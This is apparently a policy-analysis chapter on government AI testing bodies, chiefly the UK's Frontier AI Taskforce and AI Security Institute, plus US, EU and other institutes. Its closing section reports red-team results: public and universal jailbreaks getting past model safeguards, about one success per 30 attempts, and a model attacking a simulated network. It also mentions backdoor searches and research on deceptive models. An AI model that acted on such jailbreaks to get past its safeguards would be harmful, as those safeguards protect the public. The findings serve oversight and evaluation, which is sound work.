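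Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and the government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, along with its researchers, chair and advisory board. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the Taskforce's work on public services and national AI capabilities as ordinary policy functions. The institute's first task was to prepare to test the models that companies were expected to release in 2024, including open-source ones, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The department promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

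So the aims that had led the April announcement stayed in the department, and the safety work became a permanent body. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence beside Hogarth, had told the Lords that a central group of specialists brings new expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it. Amazon, where he had worked, preferred to put its specialists in the teams that had the problems. The November split made the institute more of a central group. That probably suits testing, which needs scarce people and secure computers in one place, but it revives Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 worry that no policymaker would use a measurement body's results.

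### Why the government wanted its own testers

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that somebody neutral had to develop the tests, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Hogarth told the Lords that OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess GPT-4 before releasing it, but that relying on companies to assess their own models could not last, given how powerful the technology was becoming.

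Hogarth compared AI with fertility treatment. When Britain drew up rules for embryo research in the 1980s, universities and public bodies understood the science well enough to advise on where to set limits. In AI, some of the best academics had left for companies that could give them more money and computing power, and by 2023 those companies led the field. The government could no longer assume that someone outside the industry would know what the newest models could do. He therefore called the Taskforce's core objective "state capacity".

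Hogarth's first report quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. That claim is usually used to argue for leaving oversight to the industry, but Hogarth treated it as a reason for the government to hire technical staff.

Neutral testing does not require government staff. A government could pay a nonprofit such as ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and is also independent of the companies. Ministers therefore relied on national security to justify using government staff. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to the Lords committee, added a legal argument to the familiar one about secret knowledge. Donelan wrote that tests that touch national security "could have legal ramifications for private actors", presumably because a private laboratory that gets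 weapons instructions out of a model might itself be breaking the law. The legal argument is stronger than the one about secrecy, but it is not decisive either, since a government can give contractors legal protection.

Sunak gave a more political reason in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and said Britain would build the ability to evaluate models instead of rushing to regulate. In-house testing was partly a substitute for legislation, at least temporarily.

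One expert, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, complained that the plan would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm. The expert added that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, yet seemed content to let them. The institute could not stop a release, so the criticism was right about its lack of power. It was less fair about information, because a government that tests a model no longer relies only on the developer's word for what the model can do.

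The Taskforce could not test unreleased models without the companies' help, and access was still largely a promise when the government launched the institute. For months it was hard to tell what the companies had promised. In June it was unclear what they would share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). By September the Taskforce was describing the promise as "deep model access". On 26 October Sunak said the companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access, but four days later the second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described staff as still working with the companies to secure it. The companies had also made their promise to the Taskforce, and the institute's founding paper said only that the government would seek the same for the new body.

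### From one researcher to thirty

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April. He advised the technology secretary on policy, so the department probably had nobody who tested models.

Lawrence told the Lords that he felt "a little annoyed" by suggestions that the government lacked expertise. He had worked with government for seven years, on bodies such as the AI Council, a group of outside advisers. Both men were partly right, because the British government had plenty of outside expertise in AI but almost no in-house technical capacity.

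Hogarth said he would judge progress by the total years of frontier AI experience in the research team. His reports and his evidence to the Lords give these figures:

| Date | Researchers | Total years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | No figure | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 (for January) |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | No figure |

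The 2024 figures come from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). For September, the years come from the first progress report, and the headcount comes from the Lords hearing five days later.

The total years of experience show how senior the recruits were, which a headcount would not. The ten researchers in September averaged about five years, and the 23 in February averaged a little over seven. A growing team of beginners would have been a bad sign, because the best people in the field had many other offers.

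But the total can grow quickly without much more work getting done. The Taskforce published no rule for counting people who worked part-time or came on loan, and a professor who visits once a week could add more years of experience than a full-time engineer. October's figure of 150 years is especially hard to interpret. The Taskforce said it had tripled the capacity of its research team in seven weeks. At September's average, 150 years would mean 30 researchers, but the institute had only 23 technical researchers in February. The autumn recruits may have been much more experienced, or the total may have included people who were not technical researchers. Jade Leung, one of the two recruits Hogarth named that October, had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI.

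The measure also leaves out most of the other skills that testing requires. Someone who has spent fifteen years breaking into networks, or a career in biology or intelligence, counts as having no years of experience in frontier AI.

The team's combined experience grew more slowly over the winter, by only 18 years between November and January. One senior recruit could account for much of that increase. Geoffrey Irving, hired from Google DeepMind, had eight years in machine learning by Hogarth's count. Departures may have held the total down. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to his university work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined in October to work on social harms, also left, and Hogarth said the institute would find other ways to work with her. In February he still called cumulative experience the institute's core measure of performance, but by May he was reporting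 the number of researchers instead, which is easier to check.

In September, Hogarth planned to enlarge the team by "another order of magnitude". In February, his target was 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The team had more than 30 in May, well short of the September plan.

### How the Taskforce recruited

Pay made recruitment difficult. Hogarth told the Lords that companies were offering his candidates ten times as much to stay in the private sector. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, remarked that £100 million would still buy quite a lot of AI researchers. In its October report, the Taskforce described persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge, because companies offered prestige and the chance to learn as well as higher pay. It said it could not compete on compensation but could compete on mission.

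Hundreds of people had applied by September, according to BusinessCloud, but the few dozen whom everybody wanted were hard to recruit. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung* that Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI and become the institute's chief technology officer. To ease the problem, the AI Security Institute now advertises technical jobs with a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary.

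Personal networks helped the Taskforce. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that people had been supporting it without its knowledge. Some researchers had urged their contacts to join, and some people had used up goodwill with company leaders on its behalf. In July 2023 a possible recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but probably never anyone like Irving. Irving joined about seven months later. The main theme of his *Why I joined AISI* is that coordination on AI is important and too few people work on it.

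Academics could join without giving up their university posts. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford, and Krueger had a consultative role from the start. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, lent both of its co-founders. Companies and civil society groups had offered to lend more people by November. These arrangements brought in people who would never have applied for a civil service job, but they also made the team less permanent than one would expect from its size.

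The Taskforce placed more conventional advertisements for engineers. It wanted a research engineer who could train, adapt and evaluate cutting-edge models, and a software engineer who could build tools when it couldn't buy suitable ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*.

Hogarth also promised researchers the resources they would have at a leading company. At first they used computers arranged with the prime minister's data science team. The government then offered priority access to a national network that would include two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. It expected the network to increase public AI computing power thirtyfold. But Isambard-AI was still under construction, so in 2023 the offer was more useful for recruitment than for research.

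The Taskforce needed the prime minister's support to do much of this. Sunak gave it one of his senior officials, Ollie Ilott, as director, and Donelan had personally recruited Rajkumar. A ministry that wants to copy the British team would need similar backing, and most ministries would be recruiting at a greater distance from the main AI companies.

Scherer, and later Clark and Hadfield, had doubted that governments could hire enough technical people. The UK Taskforce hired about 30 within a year, which is some evidence against the strong form of their worry. But one rich government's success gives little reason to think that a treaty requiring testers in fifty countries could find them. Even the UK recruited abroad, and it announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024.

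### Outside partners and advisers

The Taskforce always relied partly on outside organisations. By 30 October 2023 it had eleven partners, about as many as it had had researchers in September. ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the research institute RAND would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, the Center for AI Safety provided links to other scientists, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on tests of social effects.

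*Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (North East Technology Park, 2023) describes contracts with three more partners, which joined in October. Faculty, a British AI company, would measure how much language models could help an inexperienced wrongdoer, according to CFOtech UK. Advai looked for weaknesses in AI systems, and Gryphon Scientific contributed expertise in the life sciences. The last two partners were Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing sensitive data and models.

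The institute kept working with outside partners as its staff grew. By February 2024 it had more than 20 partners, and Hogarth said they were helping the in-house team build its tests. The British design therefore relied on outside expertise as much as most of the earlier international designs had. The new element was a staff inside government who could choose the questions, work on the models directly and judge what the partners delivered. Stix had argued for roughly this combination in 2021.

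The advisory board, which was outside the Taskforce, also mixed government officials with people from outside the state. It had seven members in September 2023. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and ARC co-founder Paul Christiano. Three were serving national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had led professional medical bodies, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit.

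Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Hogarth seemed to be hiring from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience after only eleven weeks and pointed to Stokes-Lampard, who had seen patients diagnose themselves with ChatGPT. He also argued that combining AI researchers with security experts was a first step towards a more varied group. This only partly answered the objection, since neither group specialises in ethics or social harm. The Taskforce hired Chowdhury the following month. After she left, the institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on social effects.

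### Conflicts of interest

A government that hires from a small industry will hire people with ties to it. According to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*, Hogarth had invested in more than 40 start-ups, many of them in AI. One was Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce was going to test.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, thought such an appointment inevitably created some conflict of interest and that the government should publish how it was managing it. Hogarth replied that he and the department's most senior official had reviewed all his investments and agreed which he should sell. He welcomed scrutiny, but added that there was some "lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job.

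The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms for handling his financial interests as chair. Hogarth sold his shares in three AI companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, at their value when he became chair, so he gained nothing from later increases. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department did not think this was necessary. He kept shares in Stability AI, which makes image and language models, under an arrangement that prevents him from profiting personally. He had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and he could not pass on confidential information.

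Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, his investment firm. He agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope and to give up direct financial interests in them, except through funds in which he is a passive minority investor. These terms cover his financial interests fairly thoroughly but, as such terms usually do, depend a good deal on his honesty about information.

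Other ties were harder to remove. Christiano sat on the board while the organisation he had co-founded was a partner. The research staff came largely from the companies and laboratories they would be testing or working with, and might want to go back. Hardly anyone else knew how to do the work, so it is hard to see an alternative. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the institute as a place where researchers can look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Government salaries removed part of that conflict, but researchers who might return to industry still had a career interest in it.

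The issue returned in 2026, when Clifford, the board's former vice-chair, took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned from the agency in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The dispute concerned ARIA, not the institute, but it shows how readily people move between the British government's AI bodies and AI companies.

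### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit opened with the Taskforce's research. Its staff, who were government employees, gave ministers ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration on AI safety.

The next day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed a separate statement on testing. The group consisted of ten countries, the European Union, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

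Sunak called the safety testing deal a "historic agreement" and said the public would no longer have to rely on companies marking their own homework, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub Rishi Sunak says*. Hogarth later wrote that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. The text of the agreement is weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise an increasing role "for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after release. A government could meet that description by telling a company to hire a private auditor, without employing any testers of its own.

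The clause on public capacity is also cautious. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own ability to test models and do safety research. The statement does not specify how much access companies must give, how long before a release, or what happens if a test finds something dangerous. It was voluntary, although Sunak said binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

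The statement gives each government a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", in line with its own laws. Most of the companies involved developed their models in the United States. If a model is only used in a country, that country's government is still responsible for protecting its citizens, but the statement gives it no right to test the model. Google DeepMind was based in Britain, but the British institute needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary cooperation to test their models.

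The statement, though hedged, contains an idea missing from the eight early designs. Governments that test a model plan to share the results, where they safely can, with other countries where the company will release it. They would also work towards common methods and lend each other staff. A country without its own testers could then learn from another government's staff without an international inspectorate. It would still have to trust that government and have someone who could understand the results.

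The agreement had some practical effect in Britain. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models from leading companies before their release. In the spring Budget, the finance minister announced that the institute had tested one frontier model this way. The summit deserves only part of the credit, because three of the companies had promised access in June 2023 and the Taskforce had been hiring since then.

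Other governments had no deadline for building anything similar. The British government offered to help those that wanted to develop their own testing capability, and the participants said they would look to help developing countries do the same, where appropriate.

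## Testing institutes in other countries, 2023 to 2026

On 1 November 2023, the day before the British institute opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would have its own AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which already tested face recognition software. Paul Christiano, from the British Taskforce's advisory board, became the institute's head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year it had tested a model from each company together with the UK institute. Its design was much like the British one, with technical staff in government, voluntary access to models and no power to delay a release.

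### What the new names changed

The British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its focus changed less than the new name suggests, because the Taskforce had already prioritized cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2023.

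The American institute narrowly avoided major budget cuts in early 2025 and had no place at the AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days after that article, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the centre would still test models with companies, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes President Trump's order in September 2026 that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

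The American institute's mission changed more than the British one's did. The duties of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which fit the original institute's mission. CAISI also assesses foreign systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and is charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty is awkward because CAISI is also supposed to share methods with those governments.

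### Money and independence in Washington

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio closer to a sixth in mid-2026. It counted part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. The article also reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

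The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration had assigned to it. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Even the higher estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing engineers for other work. The UK institute's narrow hacking tests became too easy for the strongest models much sooner than that.

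Leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer linked the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

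Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted access to it, but that presidential advisers and cabinet members largely made that decision among themselves. The centre's head at the time did hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Even so, this is close to the failure that Whittlestone and Clark worried about in 2021, a measurement body whose results no policymaker uses.

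Outsiders can no longer easily check what the centre finds. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt may not have been complete, because NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The administration has also refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

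None of this required a change in the law, because no law defines the centre's job. A House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would define it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and allow it $20 million (House Science Committee, 2026). This would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, but companies would still be free to ignore its findings.

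### The European Commission's power to test

The European Union passed its AI law first and is still hiring testers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, with a planned staff of more than 140 (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to investigate companies that provide general-purpose models and demand access to those models. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

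Testing is meant to follow requests for documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model if the documents it has requested do not show whether the company is complying. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models), particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It first consults a board of member states' representatives, and it may talk to the company before demanding access. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

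The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the detailed rules for tests by the office. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the kind of access, the conditions and a deadline. The access can include the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, and can match or exceed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a company cannot slow the test down, and can make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did. If the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

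No other body in this comparison can demand similar access. The UK institute asks for much of the same access but needs companies to agree. The certification agency that Scherer proposed in 2016 would have received source code, but only from companies that wanted a certificate.

The AI Office's employees also do not fit neatly under "staff of a national government". They work for 27 countries, which makes the office an international body, though a regional one backed by an unusually strong legal system. Its staff in Brussels are the closest thing so far to the international inspectors with legal authority that Nindler and Chesterman imagined.

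### Can the Commission's staff do it alone?

In a reply to the European Parliament before the powers took effect, the Commission said that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in late July. Either figure is small for a field in which several leading companies release new models every few months.

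The EU AI Office has been slow to hire from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised it for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its set-up, when Britain and the United States had already recruited well-known researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had left for the UK institute that year. By the end of July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

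The EU's AI Office wants to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes technology specialists who would build and run model evaluations, but the 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Applicants must be EU citizens, pass a standard EU selection test and accept an initial one-year contract, renewable for up to six years in all. These terms might deter researchers who have offers from AI companies. Eight think tanks have asked for an enforcement staff of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

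The Commission sought contractors to help the office carry out its enforcement tasks (European Commission's *Belgija*). The contracts were worth €9.08 million, and five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*).

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the winning bid for the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads a consortium that will work with the office for three years to build tests, assess frontier models and brief the Commission on new developments. The consortium will also hold workshops with the office to define risk scenarios and the thresholds that inform later tests. Because the contractors will help decide what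 counts as dangerous as well as measure it, the office needs staff who can disagree with them.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts for a particular evaluation, including members of its 60-person scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many people who test models for a living do it for the companies that make them. If the Commission applies the criterion strictly, it may not find enough experts for the most difficult tests.

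The AI Office could probably run a hacking test on one model with its own staff, given enough computing power and a good set of tasks. It would struggle to do the same for biological weapons and could hardly cover all the main models across all five risks without contractors. The legal setting also makes in-house skill more important. A company facing a fine can hire outside technical experts, who may see the Commission's evidence nearly unredacted. Even if a contractor designed the test, an official has to defend it against experts who know how such tests go wrong.

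### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Other governments used the same name for quite different bodies. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that also works on cybersecurity. Its early work was mostly guidance, such as a guide for companies on attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. It coordinates among ministries that each regulate part of the economy.

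Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its testing institute in 2024. The centre's researchers can test models, but they work for the university, so strictly speaking their expertise is outside the government, though it is well organised and under government direction. This matters less in a small state where the government and the university work closely together. Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Much of the money goes to academics through CIFAR, a research organisation, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on the government's own priorities.

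| Body | Staff | Budget | Place in government | Legal powers over developers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | £66 million a year (2026) | Science ministry | None | Runs them, with help from partners |
| US CAISSI | Under a third of the UK institute's (mid-2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Runs them, with some contractors |
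| EU AI Office | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) | European Commission | Can demand information and access, and fine companies (since August 2026) | Can run them, and commissions many |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Small secretariat (2024) | Part of its host agency's (2024) | Public technology agency | None | Mainly coordinates and writes guidance |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University researchers (2024) | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | University centre with government funding | None | Runs them, mostly as research |
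| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Small office and funded academics (2024) | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Industry ministry | None | Mainly commissions research |

The budgets are hard to compare because the bodies do different things. The EU figure covers an office that also promotes AI and enforces rules on many other systems, while nearly all of the British money goes to testing and safety research.

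### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some members, including Kenya, had no testing institute at the time. China was not a member.

The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. American, British and Singaporean staff led the first, on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, to find out whether different institutes could get comparable results from the same test.

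Singapore led the second exercise, which covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get two open models to help with crime, for example, or reveal private information. People and an AI model both judged the answers. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that tests only in English and scores the answers automatically could therefore miss weaknesses that matter elsewhere. The larger institutes were unlikely to discover this without speakers of those languages.

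A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can use software and act over many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The participants cared more about problems in the test methods than about how the models scored.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs, but the new name also describes more accurately what the members had been doing.

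The network resembles an international institution built on national capacity, since its members' own staff do the technical work and a small country can contribute something a large one lacks. But no treaty created it, it cannot demand access to a model, and no member has to act on a result. Pairs of governments have done the more sensitive work, such as the joint British and American tests of 2024. The network is therefore mainly a forum for exchange, though its members do more work together than those of most forums. The Basel Committee, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith admired in 2018, is also informal, but its members have legal power over banks in their own countries. Among the network's members, only the EU has comparable powers to test frontier models.

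According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway have led a call, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also asked for closer cooperation among the national institutes, which looks easier to achieve.

### The outside experts are still there

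The older model of reviewing existing research continued after governments began to hire testers. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with contributions from about 100 experts. Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research and cannot prescribe policy. Its advantage is that countries that would not be invited into a small network of institutes can nominate candidates, and their governments may trust a UN report more than one from London.

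Neither panel can make a company give access to a model, so both depend on what others publish. An order like the one that reportedly stopped the American centre's reports therefore leaves them with less to assess. The UK institute houses the secretariat for Bengio's report, so government staff now support the work of outside experts. Ho and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, with a commission of experts to assess evidence and a safety project to produce it. The two panels now roughly fill the commission's role, and a handful of national institutes do as much of the safety project's work as they can.

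### What a country without a testing team can do

Most countries will not have a UK-style institute soon. They can read the results published by countries that do, which is enough for many purposes because a model's hacking ability varies little from country to country. But its safeguards may vary with the language used, as the ten-language exercise found, and a friendly government can stop publishing its results without warning.

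A country can also buy tests. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's consortium, builds biological tests for the EU and had an earlier contract with the American centre. A third government could presumably buy similar work for less than the first one paid. If every government uses the same supplier, though, they will all miss the problems that its tests miss.

Small countries could pool their staff, as EU members have done. A shared office gives Malta or Estonia more influence over an American company than either could have alone, but that influence depends on the EU's common laws and courts. A regional group without shared laws and courts would still need companies to cooperate voluntarily.

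The most realistic start is probably a small team that works on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team needs no one's permission to retrain these models or remove their safeguards, whereas the UK institute has to negotiate to do this with closed models. The Institute for Progress budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee at American rates, plus allowances for overheads, computing and contractors. With those allowances, ten technical employees would cost roughly $4.5 million a year, excluding managers and support staff, though many countries could pay less. Such a team could not vet an unreleased frontier model, but it could check a contractor's work, add its own languages to a joint test, and tell its ministers which of another government's findings apply at home.

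## What government testing has delivered and what limits it

The British institute is about the most favourable case for in-house testing. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 leading models and signed access agreements with the main developers, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). If it has changed little despite these advantages, a smaller body will probably change even less.

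### What the tests found

The institute (AISI) published early results in May 2024. AISI (2024) gave several language models capture-the-flag challenges and let them use a command line, run Python code and edit files. For the harder challenges, it added the specialised software that human players use. The most capable models solved more than half of a set written for high school students. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes complete an attack on an entire simulated company network. The two tests are too different to give a rate of progress, but AISI ran both on models from several companies, which gives it a record that a single developer would not have.

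In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which AISI lists as joint pre-deployment evaluations. Given software for biological research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and publicly available ones worked in most cases. The o1 results are harder to interpret. The model had problems with reliability and using tools, and did worse than an earlier OpenAI model at reasoning and coding, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

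Raconteur also reports a much larger exercise, in which 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models produced harmful behaviour more than 62,000 times, or about once in every 30 attempts. Every model produced harmful behaviour at least once. These figures match those of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in 2025 with the institute's backing, so volunteers probably made most of the attempts. Using outsiders this way is sensible, but it makes the result a weaker argument for having in-house staff.

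The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 models (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). By 2025 models completed about half of the hacking tasks the institute rated apprentice level, compared with roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request, for every system they tested. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards had therefore improved considerably but were still not secure. The report mostly gives combined results, which are enough to show a minister where the field is going but not to help a hospital choose between two products.

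One of the most useful results from 2026 is AISI's finding that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Even if a company keeps a dangerous model behind safeguards, governments may therefore have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar one. Developers have less reason to measure this gap because it mainly concerns other companies' products.

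### Whether the findings changed anything

Organizations outside government could have done much of this work. Nonprofits also measure what models can do, and the weak safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with earlier research on other systems. The institute's main advantage in its published work is that it can run the same tests on several companies' models, including some unreleased ones.

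Its other advantage is access to secret information, which ministers cited as a reason for having government testers. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). If this work has produced findings that no company or nonprofit could have made, they are probably classified, which makes the best argument for government testers the hardest for outsiders to check.

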